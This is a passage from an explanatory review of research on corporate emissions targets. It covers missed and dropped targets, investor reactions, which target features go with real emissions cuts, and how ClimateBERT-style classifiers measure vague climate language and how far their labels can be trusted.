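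The researchers tested four explanations for the result, and none accounted for it. Investors might have reacted earlier, when progress reports showed a company falling behind, or forgiven misses because the targets were ambitious, because of the pandemic, or because emissions matter little in some industries. The only penalty the researchers found was a lower MSCI score for companies that had missed unambitious targets. But the study could have missed small or slow penalties, because there were only 88 failures and the data end in 2021, soon after the results came out.

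Announcing a target, however, raised companies' environmental scores at both rating agencies and improved the tone of their news coverage. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and lose little if it missed it.

Shareholders reacted less favourably. The 2025 study found no share-price reaction to announcements, but it could test only 90 companies. A later working paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), used a language model to find 2,417 announcements in news headlines. Over the five days around an announcement, share prices fell by an average of 0.235% relative to what the market would predict, or about €24 million for a company worth €10 billion. The fall was larger for more ambitious targets, and for companies that had outside assurance of their emissions data or had published such data for longer. Companies with larger falls later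 cut their emissions intensity more.

Investors therefore seem to regard many targets as real and costly. But the fall in share price doesn't make companies more accountable, because it happens on the day a company announces a believable target, whether or not the company later meets it.

### Why admitting a miss can cost more than silence

The three failures in the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and the headlines mentioned the misses at FedEx and Kraft Heinz. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Share prices move for many reasons, so two cases are weak evidence that the news caused these losses. If it did, the companies lost value by being open about their failures.

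When a company misses its 2020 emissions target and says so plainly in its report, it risks news coverage, which 3 of the 16 such companies in the study received. If it reports the miss only in the questionnaire or leaves readers to work it out, the chance of coverage is close to zero. A company that expects to miss its target can also drop it and announce a new one for 2030. It then has no miss to report, and the announcement may improve its ratings. Dropping the target is the safest of these choices for the company, and about a third of the companies in the study stopped reporting.

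When a company stays silent, other companies also lose useful information. FedEx's disclosures mentioned the limited supply of sustainable aviation fuel, and several news outlets and industry publications then wrote about the problem. This could help other companies set more realistic targets.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish results against their emissions targets on dates set in advance, as they do with earnings. This would concentrate attention on the results and make a missing result easier to notice.

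### Industries, newspapers and disclosure rules

Companies in high-emitting industries achieved their targets less often than companies in low-emitting ones (56% against 70%), mainly because more of their targets disappeared. The materials sector had the highest failure rate, about 14%. Only two energy companies reported a failure, but 39% of energy companies had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector. Counting only reported failures would make energy look like one of the more reliable sectors.

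Companies in countries with a freer press missed their targets less often and had fewer disappeared targets. Companies whose emissions received more news coverage also met their targets more often. Attention from journalists may push companies to keep their promises and report the results. But companies that get more coverage are also likely to be larger and better able to pay for emissions cuts, and the researchers say only that the pattern may reflect the importance of outside monitoring.

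Companies in countries that require environmental disclosure were less likely to meet their targets (57%, compared with 71% elsewhere), and more of their targets disappeared. The pattern was similar in countries with carbon pricing. In the European Union, 60% of companies met their targets, compared with 71% in the United States.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for why countries with stricter rules appear to have worse results. Companies under stricter rules may face more pressure to succeed, making it less harmful to drop a target than to miss it, much as some companies withdraw pledges under legal pressure. Or companies under looser rules may be claiming successes that closer scrutiny would disprove, in which case the stricter countries do not really have worse results. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because they are simple comparisons between countries that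 also differ in their industries, wealth and legal systems.

### What "achieved" does not show

A target counts as achieved if the company reports meeting it, even when the reduction came from buying certificates or the company met an intensity target while its total emissions rose.

The researchers checked the labels against the emissions cuts that companies reported from measures such as energy efficiency and renewable energy. Companies that achieved their targets reported larger cuts than companies that failed. This is some evidence that the labels reflect real differences, but it also relies on the companies' own figures, and some of the renewable energy may have come from certificates.

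Some targets were probably easy to meet. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) explains how a company can take credit for cuts it would have made anyway. Suppose a carbon tax makes it cheaper for a company to cut its emissions from 100,000 tonnes to 80,000 than to pay the tax. If the company then announces a voluntary 20% target, it will meet the target, but the tax will have caused the whole cut. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because only the company knows what its emissions would have been without the tax. The pandemic may also have made the 2020 targets easier to meet by reducing many companies' output that year.

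The ambition of a 2020 target did not predict whether a company missed it, so the 88 companies do not seem to have failed because they aimed too high. This is separate from how a target's design relates to the size of the emissions cuts.

The 61% is probably also too optimistic for other companies. Companies with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, and companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse records. Aldy and colleagues compared CDP's data with a database they built from the public reports of 2,986 American companies and found substantial omissions in CDP's data, especially in recent years.

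### Targets for 2025 and 2030

Many companies have already weakened or delayed targets with later deadlines. Trellis' *It's time we all come to grips with today's emissions-reduction reality* lists several examples from 2025. HSBC delayed its net zero goal for its operations by two decades, to 2050. PepsiCo weakened its 2030 goals and moved its net zero date from 2040 to 2050, and Intel quietly dropped a key commitment to cut supply-chain emissions. According to The Star's *Climate initiatives lose funding battle to AI, cybersecurity* (2026), Burberry postponed net zero by ten years in 2026, and JBS, the world's largest meatpacker, abandoned its scope 3 target the same year.

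Two large surveys from 2026 seem to disagree about how typical these companies are. In July, The Conference Board, an American think tank and business membership organisation, reported that 84% of S&P 500 companies had a climate target but that most were not cutting emissions. Among companies with scope 1 targets, 58% reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions since 2021. The figure was 40% for scope 2 and 62% for scope 3. In a poll of just over 50 sustainability executives, only 24% were confident of meeting their targets across most categories of emissions, and 55% named cost or competition for capital as a likely reason to delay or change a target.

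PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, had published a more cheerful picture in April, in its *Third Annual State of Decarbonization Report* (2026). Of the companies it analysed, 23% had raised their climate ambitions, 59% had kept them the same and 18% had lowered them. It judged 69% to be on track for their scope 1 and 2 targets, up from 65% two years earlier, and 56% for scope 3. PwC's chart also contains a less cheerful trend, because 36% of companies had raised their ambitions the year before. (PwC left out financial and professional services companies this time, so the two years are not exactly comparable.)

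Both surveys can be right, because they measure different things. PwC draws a straight line from each company's base year to its target year and checks whether the company's emissions are on or below the line. The Conference Board checks whether emissions have fallen since 2021. For example, a company might have promised in 2015 to halve its emissions of 100,000 tonnes by 2030, cut them to 60,000 tonnes by 2021, and kept them there since. The line is at about 66,700 tonnes in 2025, so PwC would count the company as on track, while The Conference Board would count its emissions as flat. If its emissions stay flat, the company will be off track in 2028.

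The surveys also cover different companies. The Conference Board's figures are for the S&P 500, while PwC's cover 3,547 companies around the world and rely mainly on their answers to CDP's voluntary climate questionnaire. Companies that answer it are probably more committed than average.

Much of the remaining difference comes from electricity. PwC combines scopes 1 and 2 and uses market-based figures, so certificates count in full. For scope 1 alone, it found only 46% of companies on track, close to The Conference Board's finding that 42% had cut their scope 1 emissions. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026), a summary of The Conference Board's report, reports that the median S&P 500 company's scope 2 emissions fell by 59% between 2021 and 2025 under market-based accounting, but by 39% under location-based accounting. Two companies, NVIDIA and T-Mobile, put their 2025 scope 2 emissions at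 zero by the market-based method, although their location-based figures were large.

Tonello notes that flat emissions do not prove that a company will miss its target. The company may have planned a large investment for 2028, or its figures may have risen because it now measures more of its emissions. In 2025 eBay adopted updated industry emission factors for its deliveries, which put it behind on its 2030 goal. It later reissued its report with the older factors so readers could compare the results with earlier years.

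Each organisation has an interest in how people read its results. PwC sells advice on cutting emissions, and its report argues that doing so improves profits. Clients are more likely to pay for that advice if they believe other companies are still committed. PwC also says it did not audit the data. The Conference Board's finding that most large companies aren't cutting emissions is more credible because its members are businesses, many of which would prefer a better result. But its advice that changing a target "isn't automatically a rollback" is convenient for members that want to weaken theirs.

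Neither survey tests whether the targets are adequate. Accenture, another consulting firm, asked whether the world's 4,000 largest companies were on course for net zero in scopes 1 and 2 by 2050, regardless of what they had promised. Trellis' *PwC says more companies are on track to hit emissions goals* (2026) reports that only 16% were, and that they produced 4% of the group's emissions.

Companies can also change a target before the result can be judged. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of the companies with emissions targets in Aldy and colleagues' database revised a target before its final year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target level, 15% raised it and 44% kept it the same. Revisions that keep the level can still change the deadline or the emissions covered. Some of these changes are reasonable corrections,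 but they make a later report of success harder to interpret. Salesforce, for example, has set a new 2030 target that requires little more progress than it has already made. If the company meets it, Jiang and colleagues' method would count the target as achieved.

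## Which features of a target went with larger emissions cuts?

Companies can meet easy targets without doing much, so the share of targets met is a poor guide to which kinds of target lead companies to cut emissions. Researchers who study this question often start from the goal-setting theory of psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, which predicts that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with an easy or vague one.

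### From a person's goal to a company's target

*The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) summarises goal-setting theory. A difficult goal makes people try harder and for longer, and directs their attention to useful work and knowledge. It works best when people are committed to the goal, have the skills the task needs, and get timely feedback. A warehouse worker who agrees to pack 40 boxes an hour, knows the job and can see the count on a screen meets all these conditions.

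A company meets them less easily. The chief executive may announce the target, but the plant managers have to reach it, and their bonuses may depend on output. A buyer whose job is to get timber cheaply has little reason to pay more for timber from a cleaner sawmill. Cutting emissions also takes skills that many companies lack, and companies usually get feedback once a year, from figures they calculate themselves.

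The biggest difference from a typical goal-setting experiment is that companies choose their own goals. In the experiments, researchers assign the goals, so people with hard goals are otherwise much like people with easy ones. Companies with hard targets may differ from other companies in many ways. Kim, Matějka and Park (2023), in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, found that companies set easier earnings targets in annual bonus plans when their markets were more uncertain, when they were worried about losing executives, and when the chief executive was more entrenched. If emissions targets work the same way, a hard target may partly reflect a company's comfortable circumstances.

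Companies can also set more ambitious targets after making progress on earlier ones. The American electric utility AEP pledged to cut its emissions by about 4% between 2003 and 2006, and then by 10% between 2011 and 2020. By 2018 it was promising a cut of 80% by 2050, and it later moved that date up to 2030. Aldy and colleagues cite AEP as an example of companies with early experience going on to set more ambitious goals. A researcher who compared AEP in 2018 with a company that had just set its first target might conclude that ambitious targets produce cuts, even though some of AEP's cuts came before its ambitious target.

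### Completing a target and cutting emissions

Some studies measure how much of its target a company has completed, and others measure how much its emissions fell. These can give opposite answers. Suppose that three companies each set a target and report back a few years later:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised cut | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Base-year emissions | 100,000 t | 100,000 t | 125,000 t |
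| Target level | 95,000 t | 60,000 t | 75,000 t |
| Emissions when it announced the target | 100,000 t | 100,000 t | 80,000 t |
| Latest emissions | 95,000 t | 75,000 t | 76,000 t |
| Cut since the announcement | 5,000 t | 25,000 t | 4,000 t |
| Share of target completed | 100% | 63% | 98% |

Company B cut its emissions the most but has the lowest completion rate. Company A has a higher rate because its target was easy, and company C because it measured from a year when its emissions were high. In this group, an easy target and an old base year would therefore each predict completion but not larger cuts.

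Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) used CDP data in *Effect of target difficulty on target completion* and found that companies with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. The link was stronger in high-pollution industries and for projects that required more novel knowledge, and weaker when companies offered monetary incentives.

This fits goal-setting theory, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from companies A and B. It could also happen if many companies with difficult-looking targets were like company C, whose 40% target looks as difficult as B's although C had made 90% of the promised cut before announcing it. Such companies would have high completion rates without having tried harder. Sun and colleagues similarly object that some companies choose targets they can complete within a year, while others set long-term targets they have no intention of completing.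 Among targets due in 2020, ambition did not predict which companies missed theirs.

*Determinants and Consequences of ESG Target Difficulty in CEO Compensation Contracts* examined the ESG targets that American companies disclosed in their chief executives' pay plans between 2006 and 2020. Companies that were more likely to meet these targets had worse outcomes, measured by workplace safety incidents and air emissions. Socially responsible investors were nevertheless more likely to invest in companies that met or beat their targets. Easy targets may have made managers less careful, or boards may have set easier targets at companies that already had poor records. In either case, completion rates would have been a poor guide to a company's safety and emissions.

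### Absolute targets, ambition and time frame

A 2019 study in the *Journal of Business Ethics* looked at emissions rather than target completion. It covered 1,335 companies in 42 countries that gave CDP details of their targets between 2010 and 2013. The study compared year-to-year changes in combined scope 1 and 2 emissions across companies with different kinds of target, controlling for industry, country, year, size, profitability, debt and research spending.

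Having a target of some kind made no significant difference to emissions, but some features of targets did. Annual emissions growth was about 2.2 percentage points lower at companies with an absolute target. If a company's emissions would otherwise have stayed at 100,000 tonnes, a gap of that size would bring them to about 90,000 tonnes after five years. Emissions growth was about 0.8 points higher for each additional intensity target.

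Companies that promised larger cuts also reduced their emissions slightly faster. Promising a 30% cut rather than 10% went with an extra reduction of about one percentage point a year. Targets that ran ten years longer went with a yearly change in emissions about 1.1 points lower, but this was not significant at the usual 5% level. The study found no general benefit from covering more emissions scopes.

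The results were less clear when the researchers split the companies into halves by emissions per unit of sales, relative to their industry. In the cleaner half, absolute targets went with a yearly change in emissions 3.5 points lower, while the size and length of targets made no significant difference. In the dirtier half, absolute targets made no significant difference, and larger and longer targets seemed to go with cuts, though both results narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The study therefore doesn't support recommending absolute targets to companies in the dirtier half.

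Company growth, rather than the targets themselves, may explain the link between intensity targets and rising emissions. A furniture chain that plans to open 50 shops has a good reason to choose an intensity target, because an absolute one would limit its growth. The new shops will probably raise its total emissions whatever target it sets. The study measured changes in total emissions without accounting for sales growth, so it could not separate the effect of the target from that of the expansion.

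The figures for time frame also need careful reading, because the study counted the years from the base year to the target year. A target announced in 2012 to cut emissions between 1990 and 2020 counted as 30 years long, although the company had only eight years left. Some of the "long" targets may therefore have belonged to companies that had already been cutting emissions for years. When a company had several targets, the study averaged them, so a 5% target and a 50% target counted as 27.5%.

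A target's ambition is generally hard to measure. Sun and colleagues compare Apple, which plans to be carbon neutral by 2030, with BP, which aims for net zero by 2050. Apple's date is 20 years earlier, but BP started with far higher emissions, so it is not clear which company has the harder target.

The 2016 and 2019 studies both relied on CDP data. The omissions that Aldy and colleagues found in that data matter less for these two studies than for recent research, because CDP covered a large share of the American companies with targets in the early 2010s but was missing 58% of such companies by 2023.

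### Long horizons and milestones

A long deadline gives a company time for investments that take years to plan, such as replacing a furnace. It also lets the current managers leave the difficult part to their successors. The average target in the 2019 study ran for 7.5 years, so the study's finding about longer targets mostly concerns differences like that between five years and ten, and cannot show what happens when the deadline is 2050.

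*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) examined targets with those longer deadlines. The study covered companies mainly in high-emitting industries, where the number with a long-term net zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. It matched companies that adopted such a target with companies that had not yet done so but were similar in market value, emissions, climate management, region and sector. The matched sample contained 906 companies, with emissions data for 2015 to 2023 from the commercial provider Trucost.

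Emissions generally fell a little more at the companies with net zero targets, especially two to three years after they adopted them. But the estimates were so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. Dietz and Hastreiter also measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel, at about 200 of the largest emitters. The falls looked larger there, but the group was too small to match companies with similar ones, so the companies compared may have differed in other ways. Targets that included scope 3 did not lead to significantly larger cuts than targets that left it out.

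These results cover only the first few years of targets that mostly run to 2050. A company that ordered a new furnace in 2022 might show no drop in emissions until 2027. But a company doing nothing would look the same in the data so far. Dietz and Hastreiter point out that greenwashing and sensibly waiting for better technology would both lead to small early changes.

Interim targets could help to tell these companies apart, and in goal-setting theory they provide feedback. Dietz and Hastreiter recommend that investors give more attention to interim targets, but they did not test whether companies that have them cut emissions faster.

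The effect of milestones would be hard to test because most companies with net zero targets already have them. Aldy and colleagues found that more than 85% of the American companies with longer-term net zero targets had also set nearer ones. They counted 676 companies with net zero targets of any date, which leaves at most about 100 without a milestone for comparison. If milestones are equally common among the companies that Dietz and Hastreiter studied, most of their sample had one and still showed no clear early effect, which would be a reason to doubt that milestones alone produce large, quick cuts.

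Companies can also miss a target and then set a larger one. The American utility Xcel Energy pledged to cut its emissions intensity by 7% between 2004 and 2012, and missed. In 2015 it pledged to bring its total emissions 23% below their 2005 level by 2017, and missed again, according to Aldy and colleagues' analysis of its power plants. In 2018 it promised an 80% cut by 2030. A study that ranked companies by the size of their latest promise would put Xcel near the top.

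### Executive pay and transition plans

Linking managers' pay to emissions should strengthen their commitment to the target, but the evidence is mixed. In a working paper on target announcements, Jiang and colleagues found that companies with ESG-linked pay were more likely to announce emissions targets and to cut emissions afterwards. Among companies whose shares reacted badly to the announcement, only those with ESG-linked pay later made significant cuts in emissions intensity.

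Ioannou and colleagues found that monetary incentives weakened the link between difficult targets and completion. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding on emissions intensity, which is a different outcome. A bonus may keep managers working on emissions when shareholders are unenthusiastic, but it also gives them a reason to argue for an easy target, since they are paid for reaching it.

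The working paper followed companies before and after their first announcement and compared them with similar companies, which is a stronger design than a single comparison between companies. However, boards that tie pay to emissions may already have intended to cut them. The cuts were also in emissions intensity, not total emissions. ESG-linked pay is usually a smaller part of an executive's package than shares, so its effect on behaviour may be modest.

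A transition plan sets out how a company will reach its target, for example by listing the investments it will make and when. So far, the case for such plans rests mostly on argument. *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account*, an opinion piece from the German climate think tank NewClimate Institute, argues that 2030 targets guide corporate strategy poorly without clear implementation plans. It also criticises existing standards for focusing on headline targets instead of the changes each industry needs. For a carmaker, such a change might be raising the share of its cars that are electric.

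Dietz and Hastreiter provide some evidence about planning, but not about whether planning leads to emissions cuts. Companies with net zero targets improved on demanding practices such as including climate change in company strategy, planning for different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price (a cost per tonne of emissions that a company uses in its own decisions). Companies without net zero targets were catching up on basic practices, such as having a climate policy.

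The improvement in demanding practices began in the year before the companies adopted their targets, mostly among those that adopted them in 2021. This suggests some companies started planning first and announced a target as part of the plan. The target may still have helped by making the plan harder to abandon.

Aldy and colleagues list companies that base their internal carbon prices, which are used for planning, on taxes or permit prices they already face. AES, an American power company, uses $5 a tonne, based on Chile's carbon tax. Such a price may help the company comply with the tax without leading it to cut emissions further.

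### Would these companies have cut emissions anyway?

The selection effect could explain some of these links. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found evidence of it in data from 2005 to 2019. Companies with lower emissions were more likely to make commitments. Among companies that made them, mostly the lower emitters later strengthened them, for example by switching from an intensity target to an absolute one. The companies with absolute targets that did better in the 2019 study may therefore have been in a better position from the start.

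Dietz and Hastreiter, by contrast, found that companies with higher total emissions were more likely than others in their sector to adopt a net zero target. Companies with better climate management were also more likely to adopt one. The selection effect may therefore be stronger for some features and industries than for others, and the companies that adopt targets may not always be the cleanest.

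The 2019 study tried to correct for selection by estimating how likely each company was to have any target and including that estimate in its comparisons. But 95% of its yearly observations came from companies that had a target. The correction also didn't account for why some companies chose absolute targets and others chose intensity targets, the choice that matters here.

A difference-in-differences design partly addresses the problem by subtracting any gap in the pace of cuts that existed before the companies set their targets. Matching each company with a similar one makes the comparison more credible. Sun and colleagues used both methods on targets that SBTi had validated, and found no clear average effect. But researchers can't match companies on things they can't observe, such as private plans to close a plant. The early improvement in planning that Dietz and Hastreiter found also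 makes it harder to say when a target's effect begins.

Data on direct emissions can help too, because energy certificates cannot lower them. Aldy and colleagues used the direct emissions that 257 American factories and refineries, owned by 35 companies, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 2011 and 2023. After a parent company adopted a target, its plants' emissions fell by only about 0.2% relative to plants whose owners never adopted one. The uncertainty was roughly 7 percentage points in either direction, so a useful cut is still possible. They present this as a preliminary illustration, not an estimate of what targets cause.

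Most of these stronger designs test whether having a target matters, while most of the evidence on particular features comes from simpler comparisons. A rule change could provide a better test of features. If a standard-setter began to require absolute targets only from companies above a certain size, researchers could compare companies just above and just below that size. These companies would be similar, and their own preferences would no longer decide which kind of target they had.

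| Feature | Direction of finding | Strength of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More difficult target | Companies completed a higher share of it | Weak to moderate | Companies may have made much of the cut before announcing the target |
| Larger promised cut | Slightly larger yearly cuts | Weak | Companies that already planned to cut may promise more |
| Absolute target | Larger yearly cuts, mainly at companies that were cleaner than their industry | Moderate for a link, weak for a cause | Lower emitters are more likely to switch to absolute targets |
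| Intensity target | Higher emissions growth at companies with more of them | Weak | Growing companies have a reason to choose intensity targets |
| Coverage of more scopes | No clear difference | Moderate | Scope 3 figures are unreliable, so a real effect could be hidden |
| Longer time frame, up to about a decade | Slightly larger yearly cuts | Weak | The study counted from the base year, which could be long before the announcement |
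| Net zero target for about 2050 | Small falls that could be zero | Moderate, from a stronger design | Only a few years of results are available |
| Interim milestones | Unknown | Very weak | Few net zero companies lack them, so there is little to compare |
| ESG-linked pay | Larger cuts in emissions intensity, but money weakened the link between difficulty and completion | Weak and mixed | Committed boards may choose such pay, and managers may press for easy targets |
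| Transition planning | Planning improved around the time companies adopted net zero targets, with no clear link to cuts | Weak | Some of the planning came before the target |

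## Does vague language in company reports go with weaker climate action?

Studies that compare the features of targets can only include companies that have set a target with numbers in it. Much of what companies write about climate change has no numbers, and researchers can record little data from a phrase such as "we aim to be carbon neutral." To find out whether companies that write vaguely also do less, researchers first have to measure vagueness in thousands of reports, which many do with language models.

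### How a classifier measures vagueness

Several of these studies use ClimateBERT, a small language model trained first on general text and then on about two million paragraphs about climate change, half of them from news articles and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. This training taught the model how people write about climate change, but not what makes a passage vague.

To train the model, the developers and their finance students labelled 1,320 climate-related paragraphs from company reports as specific or non-specific, according to the *Dataset Card for climate_specificity* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. They trained the model on 1,000 of these paragraphs to reproduce the labels, and tested it on the other 320. They trained similar classifiers to find paragraphs about climate change and to pick out those that contain commitments.

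The labels "commitment" and "specific" are broader than they sound. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) retested the classifiers and summarised the definitions behind them. A "commitment" can be a target for the future or an action the company has already taken. A paragraph is "specific" if it gives clear, tangible details about the company's own goals, actions or operations, even if it contains no numbers.

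Suppose the furniture maker's annual report contains the seven passages below. Each is one sentence to save space, but the real classifiers work on paragraphs, and the developers warn in the *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity* that the specificity classifier may do badly on single sentences.

| Passage | About climate? | Commitment or action? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong demand for office chairs raised our revenue by 4%." | No | | |
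| "Floods could interrupt deliveries from our timber suppliers." | Yes | No | |
| "We will cut scope 1 and 2 emissions from 100,000 tonnes in 2025 to 50,000 by 2035." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "In March we replaced the gas boiler at our largest factory with a heat pump." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We are committed to playing our part in the low-carbon transition." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "We continue to reduce our carbon footprint wherever we can." | Yes | Yes | No |
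| "We aim to be carbon neutral." | Yes | Yes | No |

Five passages contain a commitment or action, and three of them are vague. The "cheap talk index" is the share of commitments that are vague, so here it is 60%.

The index measures the mix of a company's statements, not the size of its promises. If the furniture maker deletes the sentence about the low-carbon transition, its index falls to 50%, although its plans have not changed. If it adds three passages about new light bulbs in three named shops, the index falls to 3/8, or 38%. A company that writes nothing about its climate plans has no index, because there is nothing to divide by. Some companies stay silent to avoid accusations of greenwashing. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) describe this practice, called greenhushing, in *Detecting Greenwashing*, a survey of 61 studies.

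### Cheap talk and emissions growth

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, calculated the index for 14,584 annual reports covering 2010 to 2020. The reports came from about 1,500 companies in the MSCI World index, which tracks large public companies in rich countries. The researchers chose annual reports over sustainability reports partly because they are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger reason to be accurate.

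Companies made more climate commitments over the decade, and a larger share of them were vague. In a blog post on the study, Bingler and colleagues reported that commitments rose by nearly 20%, while vague commitments rose by almost 80% relative to specific ones. At financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

The researchers then tested whether climate initiatives went with less cheap talk, comparing companies in the same industry and year and allowing for differences between countries. The index was about 6 points lower at companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, an investor initiative that presses large emitters to act. Controlling for companies' finances as well reduced the gap to less than 4 points. The index was 3 to 4 points higher at companies that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which published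 voluntary disclosure guidelines. Companies with SBTi targets did not differ clearly from the rest.

Bingler and colleagues also concluded that "cheap talkers" increase their emissions more, but over the whole decade they found no link between the index and emissions growth. They did find a positive link from 2017 to 2020, with a coefficient of about 0.32 for all three emissions scopes combined. If emissions growth is measured as a yearly fraction, a company whose index was 10 points higher would have had emissions growth about 3 percentage points higher.

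For scopes 1 and 2 alone, the link was less than half as strong and was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The result depends heavily on scope 3, where estimates based on spending can make a growing company seem to emit much more, whatever its suppliers do. If growing companies also write more vaguely, the link could appear even if vagueness had nothing to do with climate effort.

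The study also examined reputation, using a database of environmental news incidents. Companies with more negative coverage had more cheap talk, and companies with more cheap talk had slightly more negative coverage the next year. The second link was clearer from 2017 to 2020 than over the whole decade. A company may respond to a scandal with empty promises, which may then attract more criticism. Some companies may also be badly managed, which would produce both the incidents and the vague reports.

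### High emitters can be more specific

In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) found that larger emitters tended to write more specific reports, which suggests that vague writing is not a reliable sign of a poor climate record. They had expected roughly the opposite. They studied one recent report from each of 828 companies listed in the United States, mostly published in 2023 or 2024. They used keywords to find passages about emissions and climate strategy, and ClimateBERT classifiers to label them for tone, commitment, specificity and targets. A company counted as "specific" if more than 40% of these passages were specific.

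By this measure, 78% of the companies were specific. When the researchers sorted the companies into eight classes by scope 1 emissions, 66% of the lowest class and 100% of the highest were specific. Among the smallest companies by market value, 69% were specific, compared with 95% of the largest. The researchers still treat their hypothesis as supported because the highest emitters were less likely than some others to have ambitious targets, but the data on wording contradict it.

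This does not necessarily conflict with Bingler and colleagues' results. They compared how fast emissions grew among companies in the same industry, whereas Hassani and colleagues compared how much companies emitted across all industries. A cement maker can describe its kilns in detail while its emissions rise, and a bank that emits little itself can write in generalities. In the 2025 study, 88% of materials companies were specific but only 60% of financial companies were, so we can learn little about whether a bank or a cement maker is doing more on climate by comparing their language.

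The study's other main finding was that reports resembled each other, so much that the researchers concluded they couldn't estimate companies' emissions from the reports' features without other data. They suggest that companies copy their peers' style whatever their own plans are. This is plausible, but companies could also sound alike because they follow the same reporting guidelines. The method also makes the reports look more alike than they are, since it gives a company with 45% specific passages the same label as one with 95%.

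The study gives the share of companies with explicit commitments as 86.5% in its results section but 70.3% in its discussion. It also reports that 76% of companies had net zero targets and only 2% had a reduction target alone, which would be surprising. The rule printed in the paper swaps these two labels. This may be a typing error, but if the researchers applied the rule as printed, most of the 76% would be companies with ordinary reduction targets.

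### Finding targets is easier than judging vagueness

The target labels in that study came from ClimateBERT-NetZero, a model with a simpler task. Schimanski and colleagues trained it on about 3,500 passages to sort text into net zero targets, other reduction targets and no target. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-3.5, a much larger general model. When the researchers checked its labels by hand on 300 sentences from sustainability reports, 98% were correct.

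The task is easier because companies announce targets in standard words. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek found that searching for just five words, including "zero" and "reduce", scored 78 out of 100 on it.

A detector like this can find targets in far more text than people could read. Schimanski and colleagues ran it on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, held by American listed companies from 2003 to 2022. Mentions of net zero rose sharply from 2019, while other reduction targets came up throughout the period. This increase doesn't show that companies were cutting emissions faster, but it helps researchers find promises to compare with later data.

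The researchers also used a question-answering model to extract the details of each target. It found the right year for 95% of the net zero targets. For reduction targets, it found the right base year in 80% of the passages that contained one. Those passages made up 84% of the total, so they account for correct answers in about 67% of all passages. The model's overall accuracy was only about 68%, so it must have been wrong on almost every passage without a base year. A researcher who relied on the extracted years could therefore credit a vague pledge with a base year it never had.

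### How far can the labels be trusted?

Even the human annotators often disagreed about specificity. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 for commitments and only 0.17 for specificity, where 1 means annotators always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

The classifier learned from these labels, so it can't be much more reliable than they are. The retrained version in the 2025 retest scored 77.5 out of 100 on specificity, about the same as the original. Random guessing scored 49, and a simple method based on word frequency scored 72, not significantly worse than the language model. The classifiers may therefore depend mostly on vocabulary.

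Some of the labels are also debatable. Annotators labelled a set of chart footnotes as specific. They gave the label "non-specific" to an investment firm's statement that it uses "red lines" to exclude the worst companies, although this is a particular policy. The sample paragraph on the dataset's page is labelled specific, but it mainly explains what scope 3 covers.

Random classifier errors make differences between companies look smaller than they are. If 30% of one company's commitments and 60% of another's are vague, and the classifier mislabels one in five, the first company's index would be 38% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70%) and the second's 56%. The 30-point gap would shrink to 18 points, so the true link between cheap talk and emissions growth could be stronger than the measured one. But if the classifier makes more mistakes with some industries' vocabulary than with others', the errors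 could create an apparent link where none exists.

Vagueness and greenwashing are also different things. Capetz, Chance and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing*, found two paragraphs that the classifiers labelled identically for tone, commitment, specificity and hedging, but that experts in corporate sustainability gave opposite labels for greenwashing. One paragraph mentioned "many other risks" without listing them, which the experts saw as obscuring the facts. In the other, the cement company LafargeHolcim admitted that its industry emits a lot and that this could hurt its reputation. The wider survey by Calamai and colleagues found that researchers have no dataset of verified greenwashing cases to test their tools on, so they can only test stand-ins for greenwashing, such as vague language or an overly positive tone.

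### Why might a company write vaguely?

A company may write vaguely because it intends to do little but wants the credit. The link between bad press and vague commitments fits this explanation. But the company may also not yet know what it can achieve, its lawyers may have removed the numbers from a legally binding report, or its industry may have few concrete emissions to write about.

Each of these explanations would produce a different pattern. If lawyers are responsible for the vagueness, the same company should be vaguer in its annual report than in its sustainability report, since the annual report carries more legal risk. If a company is unsure what it can do, its language should become more specific as its data improve. If industry matters most, the link between vague language and weaker climate action should shrink when researchers compare only companies in the same industry. Bingler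 and colleagues made that comparison and still found a link for 2017 to 2020, so differences between industries are unlikely to explain all of it.

They did not compare each company with itself over time, though, so the same result could come from companies that were always vague and slow to cut emissions or from companies whose emissions grew after their language became vaguer. Tracking companies as their wording changes would be a better test, although a change of plan could still affect both wording and emissions.

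### What can a specific sentence hide?

"We cut our scope 1 and 2 emissions by 45%" would count as specific, even if the whole cut came from certificates, as in the furniture maker's accounts.

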